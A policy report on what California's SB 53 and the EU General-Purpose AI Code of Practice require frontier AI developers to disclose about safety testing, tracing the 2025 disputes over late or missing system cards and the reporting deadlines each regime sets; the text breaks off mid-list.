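# What California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice require AI developers to disclose about safety testing

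## Safety reports, California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

SB 53 and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, both from 2025, set out what developers of the most advanced AI models should disclose about their safety tests. SB 53 is a California statute and the first US state law to require safety reports from these developers. The Code is voluntary, and a developer can follow it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Until then, developers had made such disclosures mostly because they had promised to or out of habit. Both texts followed disputes over models that developers had released with a late safety report or with none.

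### System cards, evaluations and safety frameworks

A system card (or model card) is a document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, the safety tests it ran and the safeguards it added. System cards range from a few pages to hundreds. Outsiders often have no other account of the tests, because the developer runs most of them privately before releasing the model.

The most relevant part of a system card here is the section on dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure how far a model could help somebody cause severe harm, or could cause it while acting on its own. In its July 2025 account of the Code, CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers following the Code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's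 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) mentions several evaluation methods: question sets, practical tasks, standard benchmarks, adversarial testing (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour) and studies of human "uplift", which compare how well one group of people does a task with the model's help and another group does it without.

All of these tests aim to measure the most a model can do when someone works hard to draw out its abilities. Developers call that effort elicitation, and it includes better prompts, extra tools and more computing time. It matters because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens will also score badly on them, however much it knows, so developers often test a helpful-only version with few or no trained refusals. A result therefore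 applies only to the exact model tested, at one stage of training, with particular safeguards and tools switched on or off.

A score also means little until somebody has decided what score is too high. Developers settle that in a safety framework, their written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. The process in the Code, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out, runs roughly like this:

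1. The developer defines risk thresholds (the Code's term is "systemic risk tiers") and describes the safeguards that each one calls for.
2. It identifies the risks of a particular model, runs evaluations and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the estimate with the thresholds and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and goes through the assessment again.

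Suppose a developer's framework sets a threshold at "gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon". The developer runs an uplift study and a set of expert-written questions, concludes that the model is below the threshold, and releases it with ordinary safeguards. If the model had reached the threshold, the developer would have needed stronger safeguards before release, such as filters on biology questions and tighter protection against theft of the model. The Code also requires the developer to include a safety margin when comparing the model with the threshold. According to the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview, the margin accounts for tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities, abilities that emerge after the assessment, and safeguards that users find ways around.

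The developer chooses the thresholds. CSET emphasizes that it must choose them in advance, which should stop a company from loosening its standards just before a release. This does constrain developers, but less than it might seem, because a signatory can still revise its framework. The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires each revision to carry a version number, a date and an explanation, and the regulator must receive the new text within five business days.

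### The voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish a report for every significant new public release of a model more powerful overall than the best then available. Each report was to cover the company's safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as it could responsibly disclose them, along with the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The commitment set no deadline for publishing the reports.

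The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, dealt more with frameworks than with reports. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The Seoul text was vaguer about test results than the White House text. Companies promised to be open with the public about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They could share more detailed information with trusted parties such as their home governments.

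By early 2025 the main developers had promised, in some form, both frameworks and reports. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature wrote that publishing frameworks had become an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces these findings. The legislature's complaint was more about uneven practice than secrecy, which helps explain why SB 53 largely takes what the more forthcoming companies already did and makes it compulsory for the rest.

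### SB 53

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53 that would have created a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harms from the largest models. Newsom then convened academics and other experts, who published their final report in June 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that report's recommendations, and calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

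The working group called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The report is sympathetic to the law, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also helped lead the working group. According to the report, New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

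SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one whose corporate group also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties that concern safety testing apply only to large frontier developers, and only to catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or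 user's control.

In the text that AGORA reproduces, the main duties are these:

- A large frontier developer must write, follow and publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework") and review it at least once a year.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- A large frontier developer must include in that report summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
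- A large frontier developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.
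- No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.
- No frontier developer may punish the employees who handle such risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law.

A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required items, so a company that already published good system cards has little new paperwork. The framework and the transparency report are public, although developers may redact them. The internal-use summaries and incident reports go to OES, and the statute exempts them from California's public records law. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties from large frontier developers that break the rules.

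### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary guide to it, the Code of Practice. The binding requirements are mainly in two articles of the Act. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. A "provider" is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as consolidated in July 2026, requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes the testing process and evaluation results. They must give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, on request. The article requires providers to publish only a summary of the content they used for training, not their test results.

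Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The European Commission summarises four of them: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. These duties apply regardless of the provider's revenue, and open-source models are not exempt from them.

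The Act does not clearly explain what a company must do to "assess and mitigate" a systemic risk, so the Code supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with three rounds of consultation that drew more than 1,400 participants, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns models with systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" and give the AI Office a Model Report, a detailed safety report on each model. They publish summaries only in limited circumstances, which CSET regrets because it reduces outside scrutiny.

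A company that signs the Code gets a simpler way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act and a friendlier regulator, but it can still be in breach of the Act. The European Commission says that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only offers a way to meet those already in the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for that purpose. Article 53 lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but regulators assume compliance only when a provider follows European harmonised standards, which are a separate instrument. CSET therefore seems to be mistaken in writing that the Code's signatories enjoy this "presumption of conformity". Samwald and colleagues also state, in the objectives at the front of the safety chapter, that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

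Most of the big developers have signed the EU Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent from the list. Some signatures are weak evidence about safety testing, since several signatories are smaller firms and the safety chapter is optional for a company with no systemic-risk model and no plans for one. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

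A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission, it must demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means", report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

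The EU's duties arrived in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers placing new general-purpose models on the EU market must comply with the Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply as well |

In the first of those years, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The European Commission (2026) describes the period as one of "technical compliance dialogues", which it plans to continue alongside its new powers. It soon used those powers, sending the first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First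 Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

### Three ways a safety report can fail

A safety report can fail its readers in at least three ways, and a rule that addresses one may not address the others.

The clearest problem is a late safety report. For example, a developer might release a model in March and publish its system card in April, so people use the model for weeks without knowing what the tests found.

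Safety reports can also be unclear about which version of a model was tested. For example, a system card might give a score for "the model" on a hacking test, but readers can't tell whether the testers used the released model or an earlier one with weaker tools.

A developer may also rely on a private question set and its own staff's judgement to claim that its model remains below its biological-weapons threshold. Outsiders cannot check this claim because they cannot repeat the test or see how the staff reached their view.

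These faults need different fixes. A deadline addresses lateness. If it is unclear which version was tested, the developer could describe exactly what the testers had in a few lines, even in a report published a month late. Neither measure makes it possible to check the threshold claim, because a report can appear on launch day, identify the model exactly, and still rest on evidence that nobody outside the company has seen. Checking the claim requires a competent person with access to the model or the underlying results.

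These remedies can conflict. Testing takes time, and developers often adjust a model until shortly before release, so a company that must publish on launch day may report results from a slightly different, earlier version. A careful outside evaluator may need more time than the launch schedule allows. If a company gives the AI Office enough detail to test a threshold claim but publishes only a short summary, only the regulator can check the claim.

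## The disputes over late and missing reports, and their influence on the rules

Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI released four prominent models without a safety report. Three of the reports arrived weeks later, and OpenAI declined to write the fourth. All three companies had accepted the Seoul commitments the year before, so critics could hold them to a promise. California and the EU were writing their rules in the same months, but the evidence suggests that the disputes had only a limited influence on them. In California, the disputes probably strengthened the case for a reporting duty that an expert panel was recommending anyway. In the EU, the main reporting duties predated the disputes.

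Some safety reports were late even before 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card until August. In December 2024, the company was criticized for a safety report that gave benchmark results for a different version of a model than the one it had deployed, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

### Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro

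OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025 and published its system card weeks later. *Google breaks its promises* (2025), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, acknowledged that OpenAI did give some information about its safety testing to a journalist who asked for it.

The delay mattered because people used Deep Research for weeks before they could read a serious warning in its card. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests suggested its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It repeated the warning in its April 2025 card for the models o3 and o4-mini, which *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) quotes for California's legislators.

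The Gemini dispute was larger. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reported that the model went straight to the top of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. The White House commitment covered only models beyond the existing frontier, and Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as one. The ranking further weakened any argument that the commitment didn't apply.

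*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists another promise besides those made at the White House and in Seoul. In October 2023, Google accepted a G7 code of conduct in which companies promised to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of their advanced systems. Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It mainly argued that without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run safety evaluations or what they had found.

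On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had also tested it. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. It called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

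Google's defence depended largely on how it labelled the model, which it released as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" and later called a "preview". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed technical report per model family, to follow after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations, with one "coming soon". By Google's reasoning, the full report was not late, because the full release had not happened yet.

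This argument is weak because the public could already use the model, and any risk it carried did not depend on what Google called it. Google was offering the preview through two of its own services and making it widely available to American college students.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six pages "meager". The card lacked important results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. Bankston guessed, Kahn and Nolan report, that Google might not have finished its testing or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the general release. He also worried about the phrase "once per model family", because a version fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity might never get its own report, even though it can behave quite differently from the model it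 came from.

In May, Google updated the card and delayed Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for the same model. It wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking "extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations". A longer report appeared in late June.

That did not end the matter. On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports, they complained that the April card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations, and they asked Google for three things:

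- to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model;
- to publish safety evaluation reports on a set timetable for every future release;
- to name the government agencies and independent groups that tested each model, with the exact dates of testing.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was among the testers of Gemini 2.5. That was part of what the company had left unanswered in April. Google did not say in its reply what the outside testers had found.

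### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card came out. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get its own system card because it was "not a frontier model".

OpenAI had a better defence than Google. It had promised reports on models beyond the existing frontier, and it could fairly say that GPT-4.1 was not one. Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which came out two days after GPT-4.1 with a system card, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI made much the same case in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. It cited a 2023 statement that limited its commitment in this way, and its newly revised safety framework, which gives priority to deployments with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that earlier safeguards do not cover.

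OpenAI alone decided whether GPT-4.1 had a chance of crossing its risk thresholds. Kahn and Nolan point out that the company had tested GPT-4o, found some risks and judged them to be below those thresholds. It then advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether the newer model had crossed a threshold. It probably had not, because o3 was stronger and OpenAI still described its models as approaching the biological threshold in April, but this is an inference from another model's card.

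Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a narrower criticism. He wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment. He accepted that people could disagree about whether to test fine-tuned models, and said it was better to withdraw a commitment than to ignore it. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told TechCrunch that the model's improved performance made a report more important. His group later co-sponsored SB 53.

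SplxAI, an outside company that sells adversarial testing, built a financial-adviser chatbot, gave it eleven security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. CyberScoop reports that, with the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The results improved after the testers spent four to five hours rewriting the instructions for GPT-4.1. This is useful to a business that plans to switch models, but it reveals almost nothing about biological weapons or large cyberattacks. An outside test of a public product cannot replace the developer's own tests for catastrophic risk, which may need a helpful-only version of the model.

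xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and described it as the most intelligent model in the world, also without a system card. Within about a week safety researchers at rival companies objected in public, among them Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. (Barak's own employer had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier.) Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, though it had not published the results. xAI's model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

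In April, before GPT-4.1 came out, Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that if developers kept falling short, lawmakers would have to "develop and enforce clear transparency requirements". Transformer had said much the same in March. That leaves the question of whether the people drafting the rules were responding to the late and missing reports or working from something else.

### How SB 53 acquired its reporting duties

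If the disputes over late and missing reports produced the rules, the disputes should have come before the relevant text, the text should have changed afterward, and the drafters should mention the disputes somewhere.

| Date | Releases and reports | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes a working group |
| November 2024 | | First draft of the EU Code |
| February 2025 | OpenAI launches Deep Research; the card follows weeks later | |
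| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card | Third draft of the EU Code; draft report of the California working group |
| April 2025 | Google publishes six pages; OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a card | |
| May 2025 | | California's Senate passes SB 53 with no reporting duty for each model |
| June 2025 | Google publishes a longer report | Final report of the working group |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a card (9 July) | Amendments add reporting duties to SB 53 (8 July); the Commission publishes the final Code (10 July) |
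| August 2025 | xAI publishes its card; British lawmakers write to Google | |
| September 2025 | | California enacts SB 53 |

California lawmakers proposed compulsory disclosure before any of the four releases. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols, assess their models before release and hire outside auditors. The public would have received redacted copies of the records, according to Bennett. In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill singled out the largest models, ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings, and was not based on evidence about where the technology was heading. None of those complaints was about publishing safety information.

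Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the working group that followed. Li had lobbied against SB 1047. Yet MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) notes that the group's draft report came surprisingly close to the vetoed bill's principles. The draft appeared on 18 March 2025, a week before Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could have drawn on the delay over Deep Research but not on the later cases.

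The final report, published on 17 June, based its case for disclosure mainly on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. Energy companies had internal simulations of the harm their products might do, and outside scrutiny could have given policymakers that evidence sooner. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their models' risks, so the group wanted them to disclose their risk assessments, the measures they take against the risks, and the reasoning that connects the two. It also recommended a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and assessment by independent third parties. The group argued that disclosure would not be enough without those third parties, because developers can disclose only what they have understood.

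The group did use Google's and OpenAI's cards, but as evidence of risk. It quoted Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI's warning about biology. Critics had attacked the Gemini card for being late and thin, but the group still found some of its contents useful.

In the spring of 2025, SB 53 was still mainly about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. A Senate committee approved it by 13 votes to 0 on 25 March, the day Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full Senate passed it by 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). By then three of the four disputes had taken place and critics had publicly called for legislation, but the bill still did not require a report on any model.

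This is fairly strong evidence against a direct effect, but Senator Wiener may have wanted to act on the disputes and waited for political support from the Governor's own experts. MultiState suggests that the final report "perhaps gave the green light". Newsom had vetoed Wiener's last bill, so Wiener had good reason to base the next one on advice that Newsom had commissioned.

Senator Scott Wiener added the reporting duties to SB 53 on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report and a day before the release of Grok 4. In his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the working group and presented the duties as a way to codify the companies' voluntary commitments. Bennett explains that the working group had recommended the bill's per-model report. A similar bill in New York, the RAISE Act, did not require one.

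The disputes may partly explain Wiener's phrase "a level playing field", since turning a voluntary practice into law levels the field only if some companies follow the practice and others do not. Woodside, of Secure AI Project, had objected to the missing GPT-4.1 report in April, and in July his group was one of the bill's three sponsors, the outside organisations that formally back a bill in California, so the people promoting SB 53 plainly knew about the disputes. In its letter of support, though, Secure AI Project relied on the working group's report and stressed that the duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". A sponsor trying to reassure moderate legislators would have had little reason to list companies that were failing to do those things.

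### From the July bill to the September law

Bennett wrote his analysis for a committee hearing on 16 July, a week after Grok 4 was released. He observed that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which could make some models look safer than others. This complaint about uneven content applies to Meta's brief card for Llama 4 and the six pages on Gemini as much as to a missing card. Bennett cited the Gemini card to argue that developers should disclose their risk thresholds, but he did not mention that Google published it late.

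One amendment that Wiener accepted at this stage is hard to reconcile with alarm about late reports. It put most accidental violations in the lowest class of penalty, and Bennett gives late publication of a report as an example. For a first violation of this kind, the developer could have avoided a fine by fixing the problem within 30 days of a notice from the attorney general. Google took 22 days to publish its Gemini card, so it would have paid no fine if it had missed the deadline unknowingly.

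The text then changed considerably before the legislature passed it in September. The enacted column below uses AGORA's copy of the statute and, for penalties, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

| Subject | SB 53 with the July committee amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Publish the results and explain how the evidence supports them | Publish summaries of the assessments and results |
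| Risk thresholds | State in each report whether the model has reached one | Describe in the framework how the developer defines and assesses them |
| Outside testers | State how much access they had and when, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could say | Summarise the extent to which they took part |
| Reproducibility | Describe how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No such duty |
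| Internal use of models | Publish the assessments | Send summaries confidentially to OES |
| Late report | Up to $10,000 if unknowing and harmless, with 30 days to correct a first violation | Up to $1 million, depending on severity |

The legislature also dropped a requirement for annual audits starting in 2030. The final law sets a higher maximum fine for late reports than the earlier draft did, but it requires less of developers in nearly every other respect.

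Industry lobbying explains the direction of these changes better than the disputes do. In July a coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to scrap the separate transparency report and let developers rely on existing model cards, with only a high-level summary of evaluations and of any outside assessors' involvement. The coalition got most of what it wanted, since legislators accepted system cards as transparency reports and summaries in place of full results. In their late August letter, the British lawmakers asked Google for the names of its outside testers and the exact dates of testing, but within two weeks California had settled for a summary of how far such testers were involved.

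The bill's opening findings contain the best textual evidence of the disputes. In the July version, the legislature noted that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to releasing the results of risk assessments. In finding (l) of the enacted version, it instead complained that reporting was inconsistent, and concluded that mandatory reporting was necessary to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information".

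Between July and September, the legislature went from noting a promise to complaining that some developers' reporting fell short. The change came after all four disputes, and the word "timely" fits them. It is reasonable to think legislators had Google, OpenAI or xAI in mind, but the record does not prove it. The finding names no company or model, and Bennett's remark about uneven model cards could just as easily have prompted it. Whatever prompted the finding, the duty to publish a report by release day was already in the July text.

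The same goes for the definition of deployment. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the third party is mainly developing or evaluating it. It makes no exception for "preview" or "experimental" releases. This definition was in the bill by 8 July, seven weeks before the British lawmakers asked Google to adopt a similar one, although somebody who had followed the Gemini dispute might well have drafted it this way.

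### The drafts of the EU Code

The European duties are older than the disputes. The 2024 AI Act included duties on testing and documentation. Independent experts published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, almost three months before OpenAI launched Deep Research. That draft asked for a safety framework and a safety report on each model with systemic risk. By the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, the safety report had become a "Model Report" for the AI Office. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out two weeks later.

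That leaves only the revisions between March and July. The experts could have had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 in mind when making these changes, but almost certainly not Grok 4, which xAI released the day before the Commission published the Code. The disputes overlapped with this drafting, but the timing alone cannot show that one influenced the other.

The final Code's requirements also suggest that the disputes did not strongly influence it. Critics of Google, OpenAI and xAI complained that the public could not read about the safety tests. Drafters responding to this complaint would have required companies to publish their reports, but the Code requires companies to send the Model Report to the AI Office instead. Had this rule applied in March 2025, European officials might have received a full account of Gemini 2.5 Pro then, while the public still waited for Google's six-page document.

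European politicians were arguing that spring about which risks developers should have to assess, rather than about late or missing reports. In the same issue where it attacked Google's release, Transformer reported that a group of EU lawmakers had strongly criticised the new draft of the Code, apparently because it concentrated more on catastrophic risks.

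## When a report is due

SB 53 and the Code both tie the deadline for a safety report to a model's release, which means deployment under SB 53 and placement on the EU market under the Code. A company will often do both on the same day, but the Code lets it finish some of the paperwork later and sets no deadline for telling the public.

### Deployment in California

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. New York and Illinois use the same trigger in laws that start to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a comparison by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

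Giving a third party access to a model for use counts as deployment. In the text that AGORA reproduces, access for "modification, copying, or combination with other software" counts too. One outside customer is enough, and the definition has no exception for free access. Letting anyone download a model's weights (the numbers set during training) also counts, because people can then copy and modify the model.

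Giving someone access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Without this exception, a company would have to publish its safety report before outside testers could start the tests the report is supposed to describe. The exception lets a company send an unreleased model to a government institute or to contractors who try to provoke bad behaviour. The company could probably also enter the model under a code name on Chatbot Arena, since visitors' votes there measure how good the model is. But giving access to a software firm that builds the model into its own product is deployment, because the firm is using the model, not developing it.

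Early-access programmes are harder to classify. Suppose a developer lets a bank use a model for its work for two months before launch, and collects the bank's complaints to learn how the model performs. SB 53 does not specify whose purpose counts, so the developer could argue that its report is not due until the public launch.

### Substantial modification

Developers keep changing their models after release, but SB 53 requires a new report only when the change is substantial. Large frontier developers decide what counts as substantial, and each must describe in its published framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The statute sets no minimum standard for this test. Frontier developers with less revenue do not have to write a framework, so they may have no written test.

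OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both SB 53 and the Code, does not contain a clear test for when a report is due. The closest it comes is a passage on updating European Model Reports, which gives three examples of reasons to update a report: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. That passage applies only to models subject to the AI Act. Elsewhere the framework lists "the release of an updated model" as a possible occasion for lighter evaluations, which need not lead to a report.

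This looks like an omission, since SB 53 requires the framework to cover the point. A reader of the framework could not predict which updates would come with a new report in California, even if OpenAI's European criteria show how it thinks about modifications in general.

Anthropic covers its legal duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework is therefore the place to look for Anthropic's test of when a report is due under SB 53. Anthropic also proposed a federal transparency standard under which developers would update system cards when models are "substantially modified".

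California may still press for more precise tests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces as it starts to implement the law.

### Placement on the EU market

The AI Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available on the EU market. Free access counts if it is part of a commercial activity. A company that launched a model in the United States in March and in Europe in May would therefore have to submit its Model Report to the AI Office in May. SB 53's definition of deployment has no geographical limit.

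The safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues sets several deadlines around that moment:

| When | What the signatory must have done |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before placing the model on the market | Approved its safety framework |
| Before placing it on the market | Completed a full assessment of the model's systemic risks |
| By the time it places the model on the market | Given the AI Office the Model Report, unless it is using the permitted delay |
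| Up to 15 business days later | Given the AI Office the full Model Report, if it used the delay |

Measure 7.7 of the Code allows a signatory to delay its report if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report "without delay". The Code does not specify how the Office should judge good faith, or whether a signatory needs the Office's agreement before launching the model. METR summarises the rule as a duty to submit the report before the model reaches the market and does not mention the delay.

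The signatory can delay only the paperwork and must still finish assessing the risks before release. Its interim report must contain its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a training technique that other developers could copy. It can hold back the model description, the detailed record of its risk analysis and safeguards, and any reports from outside evaluators for about three weeks. During that time, the AI Office may know why the signatory considers the model acceptable but lack the evidence to test that judgement.

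SB 53 allows no similar delay. A company covered by both rules could have to publish a summary of its results in California on launch day, before it sends the AI Office the full report.

### Updating the Model Report

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Measure 7.6 gives these examples, among others:

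- the model's abilities have changed through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- companies have started to use the model in materially different ways;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- evaluation methods have improved enough to cast doubt on the original tests.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before it offers the changed version in the EU. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Once the developer approves an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access, although it can use the 15-day delay here too.

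Signatories must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip this update if the model has not changed, if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, or if they will release a more capable one within a month.

SB 53 has no equivalent to the EU Code's requirement to update a report when the evidence about an unchanged model changes. If researchers found a prompting method, four months after release, that doubled a model's score on a test of virus-engineering knowledge, a signatory to the Code would probably have to update its Model Report. Under SB 53, the developer would have to publish a new transparency report only if it released a new or substantially modified model.

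The Code is also clearer than SB 53 about changes that don't alter a model's weights. Google's Deep Think, which was delayed in May 2025, is an enhanced reasoning mode. If such a mode gives the same model much more computing time to answer, it matches one of the Code's examples, and the developer must update its report before making the change if the change undermines the case it made earlier. Under SB 53, whether a report was due would depend on whether Google's framework treated extra computing time as a modification of the model.

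### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is no more dangerous than one the AI Office already knows about. The signatory first chooses a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has gone through the full risk assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received, or any model that was on the market before the Commission published the safety chapter on 10 July 2025. In either case, the signatory must know enough about how the reference model works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

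The new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
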